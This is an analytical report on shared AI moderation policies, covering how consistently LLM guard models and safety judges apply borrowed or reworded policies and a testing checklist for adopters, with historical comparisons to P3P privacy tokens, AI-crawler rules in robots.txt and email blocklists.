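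There is little evidence so far that the teen policies are being used. Chang, Jernite and Shen, in *Open Collaboration in Action*, reported over 40,000 monthly downloads of gpt-oss-safeguard in December 2025, before the teen policies existed. The account ludovic-openai announced the policies to the ROOST Model Community in a thread titled *OpenAI's Teen Safety Policy Pack*. It had no replies in its first days, but that is too early to tell much. For now, the best evidence on whether a shared text works comes from experiments with other policies.

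### The same policy on different models

A floor would have to work on whatever model a developer uses. Park and colleagues, who work at AWS and OpenAI, tested this by giving their finished policy, unchanged, to four models. The test set had 368 sensitive prompts and 559 harmless ones.

| Model | Sensitive prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
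| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

gpt-oss-safeguard missed 13 sensitive prompts, while Llama 3.1 8B missed about 132. With the full policy, Llama did hardly better than gpt-oss-safeguard did with one line, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the text. The paper's abstract gives the range across the four models as 86.4–96.5%, which leaves out the Llama result.

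gpt-oss-safeguard may have had an advantage, because it was the researchers' main classifier while they developed the policy. The teen policies could have the same bias, since OpenAI wrote them to work with that model. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, though a small developer might well pick something similar to save money.

A policy's format also affects the results. When Park and colleagues put the same content into JSON, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 92.7% of the sensitive prompts instead of 96.5%, and wrongly blocked 1.3% of the harmless ones instead of 3.0%. An organization that converts a prose policy into a structured format may therefore unintentionally shift the balance between missing sensitive prompts and blocking harmless ones.

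Newer and larger models agree more closely. Majumdar and colleagues assembled 4,000 Bluesky posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had moderated, similar posts it had not moderated, and posts from verified organizations. They compared the labels that Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 assigned under the same policy. On the moderated posts, the two models' agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was higher on the other three groups, where most posts were harmless.

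Some of the remaining disagreements would make little practical difference. Qwen3.5 often chose "porn" where Gemma 4 chose "sexual", and a platform for teenagers would probably block both. Other disagreements affect whether a post stays up. Gemma 4 labelled some posts "rude" and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 labelled them safe and cited the exceptions. The policy doesn't clearly settle these cases. When two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and chose the better decision in each, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

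Majumdar and colleagues also asked the two models to cite the rules behind their decisions on the moderated posts. Neither model ever cited 71 of the policy's 177 rules, though some of those rules may not have applied to any post in the sample. Still, an organization that adopts a long policy shouldn't assume that every rule affects decisions. The rules that a model never uses could include the ones the organization adopted the policy for.

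### What happens when someone rewords a policy

Adopters also edit the policies they borrow, often without intending to change any rule. They may shorten sentences, replace terms or move the exceptions to the top. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured the effects of such edits. They used general-purpose models as judges, each of which read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then returned "safe" or "unsafe".

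A judge can give different verdicts even when nothing has changed, so the researchers first ran identical prompts three times. They then defined the excess flip rate:

```
excess flip rate =  share of verdicts that change after an equivalent rewrite
                  - share of verdicts that change on identical reruns
```

Each equivalent rewrite either changed sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms of the same force (such as "is prohibited from" for "must not"), or moved exceptions from inside the rules to a section at the front. Three people all had to agree that a rewrite kept the same meaning, including its strictness, scope and exceptions. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts.

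| Judge | Changes on identical reruns | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Changes, strict to lenient | Share of flips on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
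| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

The paper's headline result is that equivalent rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above the baseline, which happened with DeepSeek-V3.2 when the exceptions were moved. The detailed results include a higher figure, 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash after changes in sentence structure, but the researchers' software often couldn't read that model's answers.

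The judges tested by Weng and colleagues clearly do use the policy. Changing it from strict to lenient flipped 32–71% of verdicts, several times more than any rewording did, and almost every flip went from unsafe to safe, as it should. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". Rewording still has a smaller effect of its own, and an adopter wouldn't notice this weakness without testing for it.

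This effect also occurs in clear cases, which Weng and colleagues define as those that human reviewers labeled the same way under strict and lenient standards. For the four main judges, 18–43% of all flips after an equivalent rewrite were on clear cases. Weng and colleagues call this an upper bound, because moving an exception to the front may give it more emphasis. Excluding such rewrites, the range is about 15–34%.

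GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the study, did better. On identical reruns, 6.3% of its verdicts changed, and rewording the policy had no measurable effect beyond that. Nearly a third of its flips were still on clear cases, but rewording probably didn't cause them. A better model can apparently be insensitive to wording and still give inconsistent answers.

In another test, the researchers added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee. This changed 2.5–10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, perhaps because official-looking details make a policy seem stricter. The highest rate was for GPT-5.4-mini, which is also the least stable on identical reruns. A policy file needs these details for provenance, so it may be safest to keep them in the file but remove them before the text reaches the guard model.

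Running different models limits homogenization among organizations that share a text. For any two judges, fewer than one in five of the cases that flipped for either one flipped for both, and pairs of judges reached the same verdict on identical cases 63–88% of the time. However, a teenager might get an answer in one app and a refusal in another under the same published rule.

These figures come mostly from one short English policy. With a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate of the four main judges to the largest. An adopter therefore can't rely on a published ranking of models to predict which one will be steady on the teen policies.

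### Guard models that hardly respond to the rules

A more serious problem is that specialized guard models can keep flagging a conversation after the rule it broke is removed from the policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule in a longer policy, deleting only that rule and running the guard again. The correct verdict was then "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%.

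Some of those verdicts may be defensible, because another rule in the policy could cover the same conversation. But DynaGuard's accuracy also fell by 7.4 percentage points when Li and colleagues only changed the order of the rules. When they deleted the entire policy, the models they tested called nearly everything safe. DynaGuard responds to whether a policy is present, but it often fails to base its verdict on the relevant rule.

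Li and colleagues designed a guard, LPG, to fix this by naming the rule behind each verdict. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested it in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* by replacing the violated rule with one that permitted the same behaviour. LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, even though it pointed to the right place in the list 91–95% of the time. A log of which rule a guard cited is therefore weak evidence that the rule determined the verdict.

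A further test was designed to rule out shortcuts. Each set combined two opposite rules with two situations. For example, one rule might require companies to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90, while one company deletes its data after 30 days and another after 400. Each company breaks one rule and follows the other, so a guard can only reliably get all four combinations right by comparing the rule with the facts. LPG got all four right in 1.0% of sets, compared with the 6.25% expected from random guessing.

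A general-purpose model that had to answer in a single token got none of the sets right. When it could reason step by step, it got about three-quarters of a smaller sample right. gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons before it answers, so it may also do better than the single-token result, but Sadhu and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

Guard models with a built-in policy are even harder to redirect. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own categories of harm. With the new policy, the share of harmless posts from verified organizations that Llama Guard flagged fell from 15.3% to 4.5%, and its F1 score on random posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24. But Llama 4, the general-purpose model that Meta adapted to make Llama Guard, scored 0.44 with the same policy, so safety training had apparently made the model worse at following other organizations'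 policies.

Mistral AI's Shieldstral, a guard model designed for custom policies, did no better. It flagged 34.2% of the random posts under Bluesky's policy, while the human reviewers judged 2.7% of them harmful.

The same problem appears with images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a test that shows a model the same image under different policies. For example, a medical-education service might allow a nude image that a family service would block. The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of policies that require different answers for the same image, and gives credit only if the model gets both right.

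Random guessing would score about 25 out of 100. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6, and five other specialized guards scored between 3.2 and 10.5. They scored below chance because they usually gave the same answer under both policies. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6. A guard that Song and colleagues trained on matched pairs of this kind scored 72.1, so guard models can learn to follow policy changes if developers train them to.

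### When a local override has no effect

A local override works only if the guard model responds to it. Suppose a charity runs a chatbot for teenagers with eating disorders. It borrows OpenAI's policy on harmful body ideals and adds an exception so that users can describe their own symptoms. If the guard model mostly relies on what it learned in training, it will keep blocking those messages. The charity's staff, seeing the exception in the file, could reasonably believe it was working.

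Conversely, a school could add a ban on extreme dieting tips to its copy of the policy, but a guard that learned to treat such tips as harmless might still let them through, and probably nobody would complain.

Uniformity can come from the guard model as well as from the shared file. If two charities write opposite exceptions but use the same guard model, and that model doesn't respond to differences in policy text, they will make the same decisions, even though an auditor comparing their files would find different policies. Counting how many organizations use a policy file could therefore overstate or understate homogenization, depending on which guard models they run.

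It also limits how quickly a maintainer can fix an error that has spread to adopters. Correcting the shared text fixes an error in that text, but only for adopters whose guards respond to the change. If the error comes from a guard's training, editing the text may do nothing, and adopters must switch models or wait for the developer to retrain the guard.

Many overrides are naturally written as exceptions, which are difficult even for strong models to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each. The models had to identify every broken rule and no others. GPT-5.5, the best of them, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, and in 35.3% when the policies also contained exceptions and conditions that changed how other rules applied. Rewriting the policies in invented terminology reduced its success rate to 12.9%.

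This test is strict, because an answer fails if it gets one rule wrong, and a deployer often needs only a correct yes or no. Models released since June may also do better. But given the drop, an adopter should probably first check its exceptions and any in-house terms that a model couldn't have learned in training.

### What to test before using a borrowed policy

The test cases in the OpenAI repository show whether the adopter's model reproduces OpenAI's judgements, but not whether those judgements suit the adopter. To check that, the adopter also needs cases from its own users, labelled by its staff before anyone sees the model's answers.

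An adopter could then run these checks on the exact model and settings it plans to use:

1. **Repeat.** Run every case several times without changing anything. The share of verdicts that change is the baseline for the other checks.
2. **Remove the policy.** See how the guard labels the cases without any rules. One team at a hackathon that Chang and colleagues describe did this with gpt-oss-safeguard to find its built-in preferences.
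3. **Delete one rule.** Rerun cases that break only that rule. They should now pass.
4. **Reverse one rule.** Replace a ban with explicit permission and rerun the same cases. If the verdicts stay the same, editing the file will not control this guard.
5. **Reword.** Change the phrasing and move the exceptions, then subtract the baseline from the share of verdicts that change.
6. **Test each override with a pair of cases.** One should fall just inside the exception and the other just outside it.

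The test cases should include plenty of harmless messages, because most real messages are harmless. Suppose one message in 100 breaks a rule, and the guard is as accurate as gpt-oss-safeguard was in Park and colleagues' test. Out of 10,000 messages, it would catch about 97 of the 100 violations but also flag about 297 harmless messages, so three out of four flags would be wrong. On the random Bluesky posts, about 45% of flags were wrong even for the model with the best F1 score.

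An adopter should repeat the checks whenever the model changes, including when the supplier upgrades it automatically, because the same text can produce different decisions on a different model. A translated policy needs its own test cases in the new language.

Weng and colleagues ran 300 cases from their main benchmark eight times each, or 2,400 runs in total, to reliably detect an excess flip rate of five percentage points. Finding and labelling 300 realistic cases takes much more effort than running the model on them, and the small developers who would benefit most from a borrowed policy are the least likely to have such cases. For them, the test cases that OpenAI published may be as valuable as the prompts.

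## Policy files that websites copied: P3P and AI rules in robots.txt

Website administrators have twice faced much the same problem as those small developers. They needed a policy that software could read, but few knew how to write one, and many copied a text that someone else had posted. This happened first in the 2000s with P3P, a standard for privacy policies, and again from 2023, when sites began using the much older robots.txt file to turn away AI crawlers.

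### P3P and the cookie filter

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, in 2002. A site described its handling of personal data in a fixed format, and the visitor's browser compared that description with the visitor's preferences. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) explains that the standard had two formats. A full policy was a detailed file. A compact policy was a string of short codes, called tokens, and covered only cookies, the small records that a site stores in a browser to recognise a visitor.

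One such string was `CAO PSA OUR`. CAO means visitors can see their contact details and some of the other information the site holds about them. PSA means the site analyses behaviour under an ID code instead of a person's name. OUR means only the site and companies helping it to serve the visitor receive the data. The string omits what kinds of data the site collects and how long it keeps them, both of which a valid policy must state. Under P3P, a missing token counts as a denial, so a site that sends this string in effect claims to collect no data.

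Internet Explorer, then the most widely used browser, filtered cookies based on compact policies. By default, it restricted cookies that collected identifiable information without giving people a choice. It deleted these cookies at the end of the session if they came from the site itself, and rejected them if they came from a third party, such as an advertiser with a banner on the page. It also rejected any third-party cookie that had no compact policy.

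But the filter only looked for combinations of tokens that it considered unacceptable. It skipped tokens it did not recognise, and it did not check whether required tokens were missing or whether tokens contradicted each other. A third party therefore faced these outcomes:

| What it sent with its cookie | What Internet Explorer did |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Rejected the cookie |
| An accurate policy admitting to identifiable data and no choice | Rejected the cookie |
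| An inaccurate policy without the offending tokens | Accepted the cookie |
| A made-up word | Accepted the cookie |

Amazon's entire compact policy in 2010 was the made-up token `AMZN`. Facebook's in 2009 was `HONK`.

People knew about the loophole before W3C had finished the standard. In January 2002, somebody proposed a compact policy that would pass the filter but include an extra token meaning, roughly, "just kidding". Cranor (2002) replied on a W3C mailing list that unknown tokens do not change what a policy means, so the site would still be making a statement about its practices. She added that many people expected the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to consider this deceptive.

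### Thousands of copies of a false policy

In August 2010, Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and checked them automatically for invalid, missing and contradictory tokens. They found errors in 11,176, or 34%. Many of the sites shared a domain, and counting each distinct policy only once per domain lowered the share to 24%. Of the 100 most visited sites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those (44%) had errors. Internet Explorer would have accepted cookies from about 98% of the sites with faulty policies.

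The researchers noticed that many policies were identical. They traced one of them, `CAO PSA OUR`, to Microsoft's support website, which recommended it as a workaround. The string appeared 2,756 times, a quarter of all the faulty policies. Only 31 of the sites using it had the full policy that the standard required.

Microsoft was trying to solve a real problem with how Internet Explorer handled frames. The browser treated a page shown inside another page's frame as a third party, even when both came from the same server. It then blocked the inner page's cookies, and the site lost track of its visitor. These false positives created a demand for ways around the filter. Many of the administrators who copied the string were probably trying to fix a broken website and weren't thinking about privacy.

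A blog post at the technical publisher O'Reilly recommended a different string, which it said would get a cookie past any privacy setting. Leon and colleagues found this string 4,360 times, on 13% of all the sites, making it the most widely copied compact policy. It contained none of the errors they tested for, so a validator would have passed it, and it does not count towards the 34%. They examined 30 of the sites that used it by hand. Half had no readable privacy policy, and none of the policies on the other 15 properly matched the tokens. The 30 sites were not a purely random sample, but if they are typical, about 47% of the compact policies in the study were unreliable.

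Some errors spread through hosting companies. Six domains accounted for nearly 40% of the faulty policies, and one of them, tripod.com, for 23%. Six corrections could therefore have repaired more than 4,000 sites. This fits Hedden and Raghavan's argument that shared faults are easier to remove when they come from a single system, although someone must still be willing to remove them.

Outside certification did not help much either. TRUSTe, which awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of those sites had errors in their compact policies.

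Leon and colleagues found no copies of one example policy, which someone had posted in an answer on a popular question-and-answer site. The answer warned that the policy might not apply to other websites and that sending a false one meant lying to users. Leon and colleagues attribute the lack of copies to this warning. This is weak evidence, since few people may have read the answer, but organizations that share an AI policy could easily add a similar warning.

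### How P3P ended

W3C stopped developing P3P in 2006. Microsoft later dropped support for it in Windows 10, and W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

Early critics had complained that P3P was hard to implement and had no means of enforcement. *Many Failures*, by the privacy group World Privacy Forum, discusses P3P in a history of industry self-regulation. Leon and colleagues were less hostile to the format. This may be because one of them, Cranor, had been on the steering group that worked out its specifications (IAPP, *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*, 2010). They describe tools that P3P made possible, such as search results with privacy information and standard privacy labels modelled on nutrition labels, and blame P3P's failure on weak incentives to be accurate.

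The researchers proposed two remedies. The first was for Internet Explorer to treat faulty policies as unacceptable, which would have given companies a reason to correct them. The researchers conceded that errors that were harder to detect might then have increased, and the popularity of the O'Reilly string suggests that they would have. The second remedy was legal action. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was binding, and the FTC appeared to have the authority to act against false ones, but by 2010 it had not done so. Private plaintiffs suing Facebook over tracking later filed the study as an exhibit in *In Re FACEBOOK INTERNET TRACKING LITIGATION* (2015).

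### When an organization would post a false AI policy

P3P is a poor guide to whether organizations will falsify AI policy files. A shop that loads a policy file into its own chatbot has little reason to falsify it, because doing so would only give its own chatbot the wrong rules.

The incentive returns when outsiders reward an organization for having a file. For example, a hospital might buy only from suppliers that provide a Policy Card. A supplier whose card lacked the regulatory references that Mavračić's validator requires could copy them from a card that passed. The signed statements in Microsoft's proposal for dealings between companies have a similar weakness, because a signature identifies who made a statement but does not show that the statement is true.

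A stricter schema would catch `HONK` but not the O'Reilly string. To find out whether a policy is true, an outsider has to examine what the system does, for instance by sending test cases to the deployed chatbot and comparing its answers with the file. This is more work than reading the file, but it is feasible with a chatbot. Internet Explorer could not have done it, because a browser can't see what a company does with data after collecting it.

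### How robots.txt works

A robots.txt file tells crawlers which parts of a website they may visit. The format dates from 1994, and the IETF standardized it in 2022. A site puts the file at a fixed address, and a crawler is supposed to read it before anything else:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

In the first three lines, the site owner asks two crawlers, GPTBot and CCBot, to stay away from the whole site. GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot belongs to the non-profit web archive Common Crawl. The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name, and in the last line the owner asks those crawlers to avoid one folder.

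Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, since a crawler can ignore the file or never open it. The incentives are therefore the reverse of those in P3P, where a site could gain by misleading the browser. A site has little to gain from publishing a false robots.txt file, but a company that wants the content may gain by disregarding the site's rules.

A site that wants to use robots.txt to refuse AI training also has to know the exact name of each company's crawler, and companies keep introducing new crawlers.

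### Blocking the wrong crawlers

In July 2024, 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024) reported that hundreds of sites, including Reuters and the magazine publisher Condé Nast, had tried and failed to block the AI company Anthropic. Their robots.txt files named two crawlers that the company no longer used, `anthropic-ai` and `Claude-Web`, but not its active crawler, ClaudeBot.

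The finding came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI training data. The lead author, Shayne Longpre, said sites were "not blocking the crawlers that they think they are blocking". Administrators had apparently copied old lists from one another. 404 Media found little public evidence outside those lists that `anthropic-ai` had ever existed, although Anthropic said it had once used both names. The Wall Street Journal and other News Corp sites were blocking `Perplexity-ai`, which may never have existed either. The AI search company Perplexity calls its crawler PerplexityBot.

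After the article appeared, Anthropic told 404 Media that it had set ClaudeBot to obey any rules that sites had written for the two retired names. This made every stale file effective at once, without any action by the sites. But only the company reading the files could do this, and nothing obliged it to. The stale files also gave no protection from ClaudeBot until Anthropic made the change, and the company did not tell 404 Media when that was.

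The old names went on spreading. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, tracked the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and recorded how many told each crawler to stay away entirely:

| Name in the file | Status from July 2024 | May 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `anthropic-ai` | Retired | 11.1% | 43.5% |
| `Claude-Web` | Retired | 9.9% | 41.6% |
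| `ClaudeBot` | Active | 6.5% | 42.0% |

By May 2025, almost as many sites named the active crawler as named the retired ones, so newer lists had evidently added it. But the number of sites naming the retired crawlers had roughly quadrupled in the same year, which is hard to explain unless sites were copying lists that included all three.

Obsolete names in robots.txt are harmless, so nobody has much reason to remove them. Obsolete text in an AI policy can cause problems, because longer prompts make OpenAI's guard model less reliable, according to the company's guide. The problem of missing names applies most directly to policy engines, where a copied rule does nothing if the new company's tool has a different name, just as a rule for `Claude-Web` had no effect on ClaudeBot. A guard model interprets meaning, so it would probably handle a new name, but it could still miss a new kind of harm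 that an old prompt doesn't describe.

### How many sites name AI crawlers, and which crawlers comply

Sites adopted these rules quickly. OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot in August 2023. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano used the HTTP Archive's monthly data on millions of websites and counted nearly 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot by the end of that month and 578,000 by November. In July 2025, almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had a rule for GPTBot.

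*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) followed about 40,000 consistently popular sites until October 2024. By then, 12–14% of the largest sites and 8–10% of the rest completely disallowed at least one AI crawler by name. But 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many because their owners had agreed terms for AI use in a licence.

To find out which crawlers comply, Liu and colleagues set up two websites. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited over the next six months. Seven obeyed, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Apple. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, visited once without reading the file.

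Assistants that fetch a page at a user's request obeyed robots.txt much less often. The researchers prompted ChatGPT, Meta's assistant and many third-party apps in ChatGPT's store to open the test sites. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant complied, but of the 23 crawlers the apps relied on, only one read and obeyed the file, and 20 never requested it. Most of the large companies, which have reputations to protect, therefore followed the published rule, while hardly any of the small ones did.

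Sites can also refuse to answer a crawler, which doesn't require the crawler's cooperation. Liu and colleagues estimated that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites did this to Anthropic's crawlers. Only 2% of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so counting published files misses much of this blocking.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organization Media Bias/Fact Check. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites disallowed at least one AI crawler. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites named fewer than one. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites had disallowed at least one AI crawler.

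The researchers worry that AI companies will train on a larger proportion of false material. That would be an unwanted effect of many publishers making the same choice, one that makes sense for each of them. But the researchers did not examine any training data, and their other measurements suggest that misinformation sites are more open than reputable ones by much less than the sites' robots.txt files indicate. When they sent requests under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites appeared to refuse them. Under the name `anthropic-ai`, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

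The news sites' rules also show little tailoring. When a reputable site named an AI crawler, it banned that crawler from the entire site 98.4% of the time. The format allows much finer choices. Vimeo, for example, lets GPTBot read its blog and marketing pages and asks it to avoid everything else. Publishers may want total bans, but pasting in a list would also produce them.

### Maintained lists and default files

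Sites can avoid stale copies by subscribing to a list that somebody keeps up to date. A public project called ai.robots.txt maintains one, with notes on who operates each crawler, what it does and whether it obeys robots.txt. A copy made once will go out of date, but a site can have a script fetch the list regularly. A service called Dark Visitors offers automatic updates from its own database.

A subscriber gets new crawler names without following the news, but also gets the maintainer's judgement about what counts as an AI crawler. The version of the ai.robots.txt list that Calvano used in 2025 includes `facebookexternalhit`, which Facebook uses when people share links, with a note that it is "likely used as an AI crawler as well". Liu and colleagues saw Meta's assistant fetch pages under that name, but a shop that depends on Facebook for customers might not want to risk losing its link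 previews. The list also includes Scrapy, a general-purpose tool for collecting web pages, and several crawlers whose operators are "unclear at this time". It still described `anthropic-ai` as collecting training data a year after Anthropic said it had retired the name.

Many site owners never see such a list, because their hosting company writes the file. Liu and colleagues studied the files on more than 1,100 websites of professional artists, a group with strong views on AI training. Most of the artists used one of a few large hosts, and on each of these hosts except Squarespace, all the artists' files were identical.

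| Host | What the artist can change | Artists' sites that disallow an AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Carbonmade | Nothing; the host disallows GPTBot and CCBot | 100% |
| ArtStation | Nothing | 0% |
| Wix (paid) | The whole file | 0% |
| Squarespace | One switch that disallows ten AI crawlers | 17% |

The robots.txt files mostly record what the host decided, since it is unlikely that every artist on Carbonmade objects to AI crawlers and that nobody on ArtStation does. In a separate survey of 203 artists, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of those artists said they would probably use it. Wix lets users edit the whole file, but this made no difference, and the researchers themselves found the controls confusing. Squarespace's switch did produce some variety, although users can only block all the crawlers it covers or none, and the settings page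 does not list which ones those are.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for other people's websites, can have a similar effect on a larger scale. A fifth of the 10,000 most popular sites used it in October 2024. Calvano reports that Cloudflare and Squarespace appear to add AI crawlers to customers' robots.txt files automatically. He suspects that such platforms are the reason so many ordinary sites have rules that both allow and disallow AI crawlers, a pattern less common among the most popular sites.

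Cloudflare also offers a separate switch that blocks AI crawlers outright, but it did not document which ones. Liu and colleagues sent requests to their own site under hundreds of names and found that the switch blocked 17 AI crawlers. Only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites they could classify had turned it on.

Managed files reduce the number of stale rules, but thousands of sites then share the maintainer's omissions. An AI company reading the file also cannot tell whether the site owner chose a rule or never knew it was there. The same could happen with AI policies if a chatbot platform switched on a default policy for all its customers. Artists on Squarespace and the paid version of Wix could change the file, but most left it as it was. If the chatbot platform's customers did the same, its choice of default would matter more than the options it offered.

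### One signal for all AI training

Another way to avoid stale names is to name purposes instead of crawlers. The IETF's AI Preferences working group has been trying to do this for nearly two years. It has adopted two drafts. One defines categories of use, such as AI training, and the other specifies how a site attaches its preferences to its content.

The IETF AIPREF Working Group has made slow progress. According to a summary of its discussions, a final call for comments ended without consensus, and the chairs then proposed cutting the contentious terms and settling on a minimal version. They also stressed that the group is not building enforcement mechanisms. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for both documents, but that month's draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect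 consensus.

*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that in early November the group had nearly agreed on a definition of AI training and had mostly reached provisional agreement on one for search. The group was still arguing about what happens after training, such as when a chatbot looks up a web page to answer a question.

On 30 October 2026 four large companies went ahead on their own. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a proposal by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, uses ordinary robots.txt rules with a name that belongs to no crawler. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces an example that refuses training on everything except a press kit:

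```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

One advantage of this design is that existing software can read it. Google's software discards lines it does not recognise, so it would have ignored a new kind of instruction. Sites would also no longer have to extend their lists every time a participating company launched a crawler.

The proposal has no official standing at the IETF, and the working group has not yet considered it. Cooper thinks that may not matter, because support from the four largest search and AI providers could make it the standard in practice. All four have promised to support it by 2027. Compliance is still technically voluntary, but most of the largest American and European AI companies have signed a code of practice under the EU AI Act that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences.

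The signal has not yet taken effect, but the companies already differ on what it covers. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes it as a preference about training foundational generative models. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google it will also stop Gemini from using a site's pages to support its answers. The signal may therefore block too much for a publisher that wants to stay out of training but still appear in Gemini's answers. Two guard models can similarly apply the same prompt differently.

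The change will also make more files out of date. A general rule for all crawlers, written with an asterisk, does not count as a training preference under the proposal, so a site that already blocks them all must still add the new lines. Some sites now opt out of AI use at Microsoft with older page labels called NoArchive and NoCache. Rijo reports that Microsoft will stop treating those labels as an opt-out on 1 March 2027, and any site that has not switched by then will lose its protection.

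## Shared blocklists for email, Mastodon and Bluesky

A robots.txt file works only if the crawler cooperates. Spammers and harassers don't cooperate, so people who run mail servers and social networks have to block them. Because these operators mostly block the same senders, they share blocklists of servers or accounts to refuse. A wrong entry cuts off the party it names from every adopter at once, even if that party has never dealt with the person who made the list.

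### How a mail server checks a list

Every computer that sends email has a numerical address. Most email blocklists publish bad addresses through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names such as example.com into numbers. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, date the first public list of this kind to 1997 and put the number in operation by 2012 at more than 700. A check works like this:

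1. A computer at 192.0.2.25 tries to deliver a message.
2. The receiving mail server reverses the address, adds the name of the list, and looks up `25.2.0.192.dnsbl.example.com`.
3. If the lookup returns a code, usually 127.0.0.2, the address is on the list. If no such name exists, it isn't.
4. The mail server rejects the message, or counts the listing as one factor in a spam score.

Most mail servers look up each sender in the blocklist when a message arrives, instead of keeping a copy of the list. Whoever controls the list's domain name therefore decides the result of each lookup. This ties the adopter more closely to the maintainer than the subscriptions that Open Policy Agent supports, because a policy engine that fetches new rules every 20 seconds still holds a copy that somebody can inspect.

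Email blocklists helped reduce the number of open relays, mail servers that forward messages for anybody, which spammers once relied on heavily. According to Spamhaus, which runs blocklists itself, administrators discovered that their servers were open relays when other servers rejected their legitimate mail. They then fixed the problem and asked to come off the lists, so these false positives were part of how the lists worked. The number of active open relays levelled off at 200,000 to 250,000 in 2002, then fell, and by 2005 or 2006 they hardly mattered. Better mail software probably helped too, and spammers moved on to computers infected with viruses.

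### When closing lists blocked all email

Joe Jared ran relays.osirusoft.com, a popular service that combined several blocklists. Attackers flooded it with traffic in August 2003, and *Status of relays.osirusoft.com* (2025) recounts how he gave up and closed it. On 26 August the service began returning 127.0.0.2 for every lookup. In a reply to an administrator on a mailing list for the mail program Exim, Barratt (2003) thought Jared was trying to discourage people from using the service.

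Mail servers that consulted the list started rejecting all incoming mail. The FTC's servers were among them, according to a news item that Scheidell (2003) forwarded to a security mailing list in *Someone hacked anti-spam database. World bouncing email*. In *relays.osirusoft.com*, Welty (2003) warned other network operators to stop using the service, and noted that anyone still using it would not receive his warning. Operators had seen lists close this way before. In the discussion that followed, one participant complained that such closures only convinced people that volunteer lists were more trouble than they were worth.

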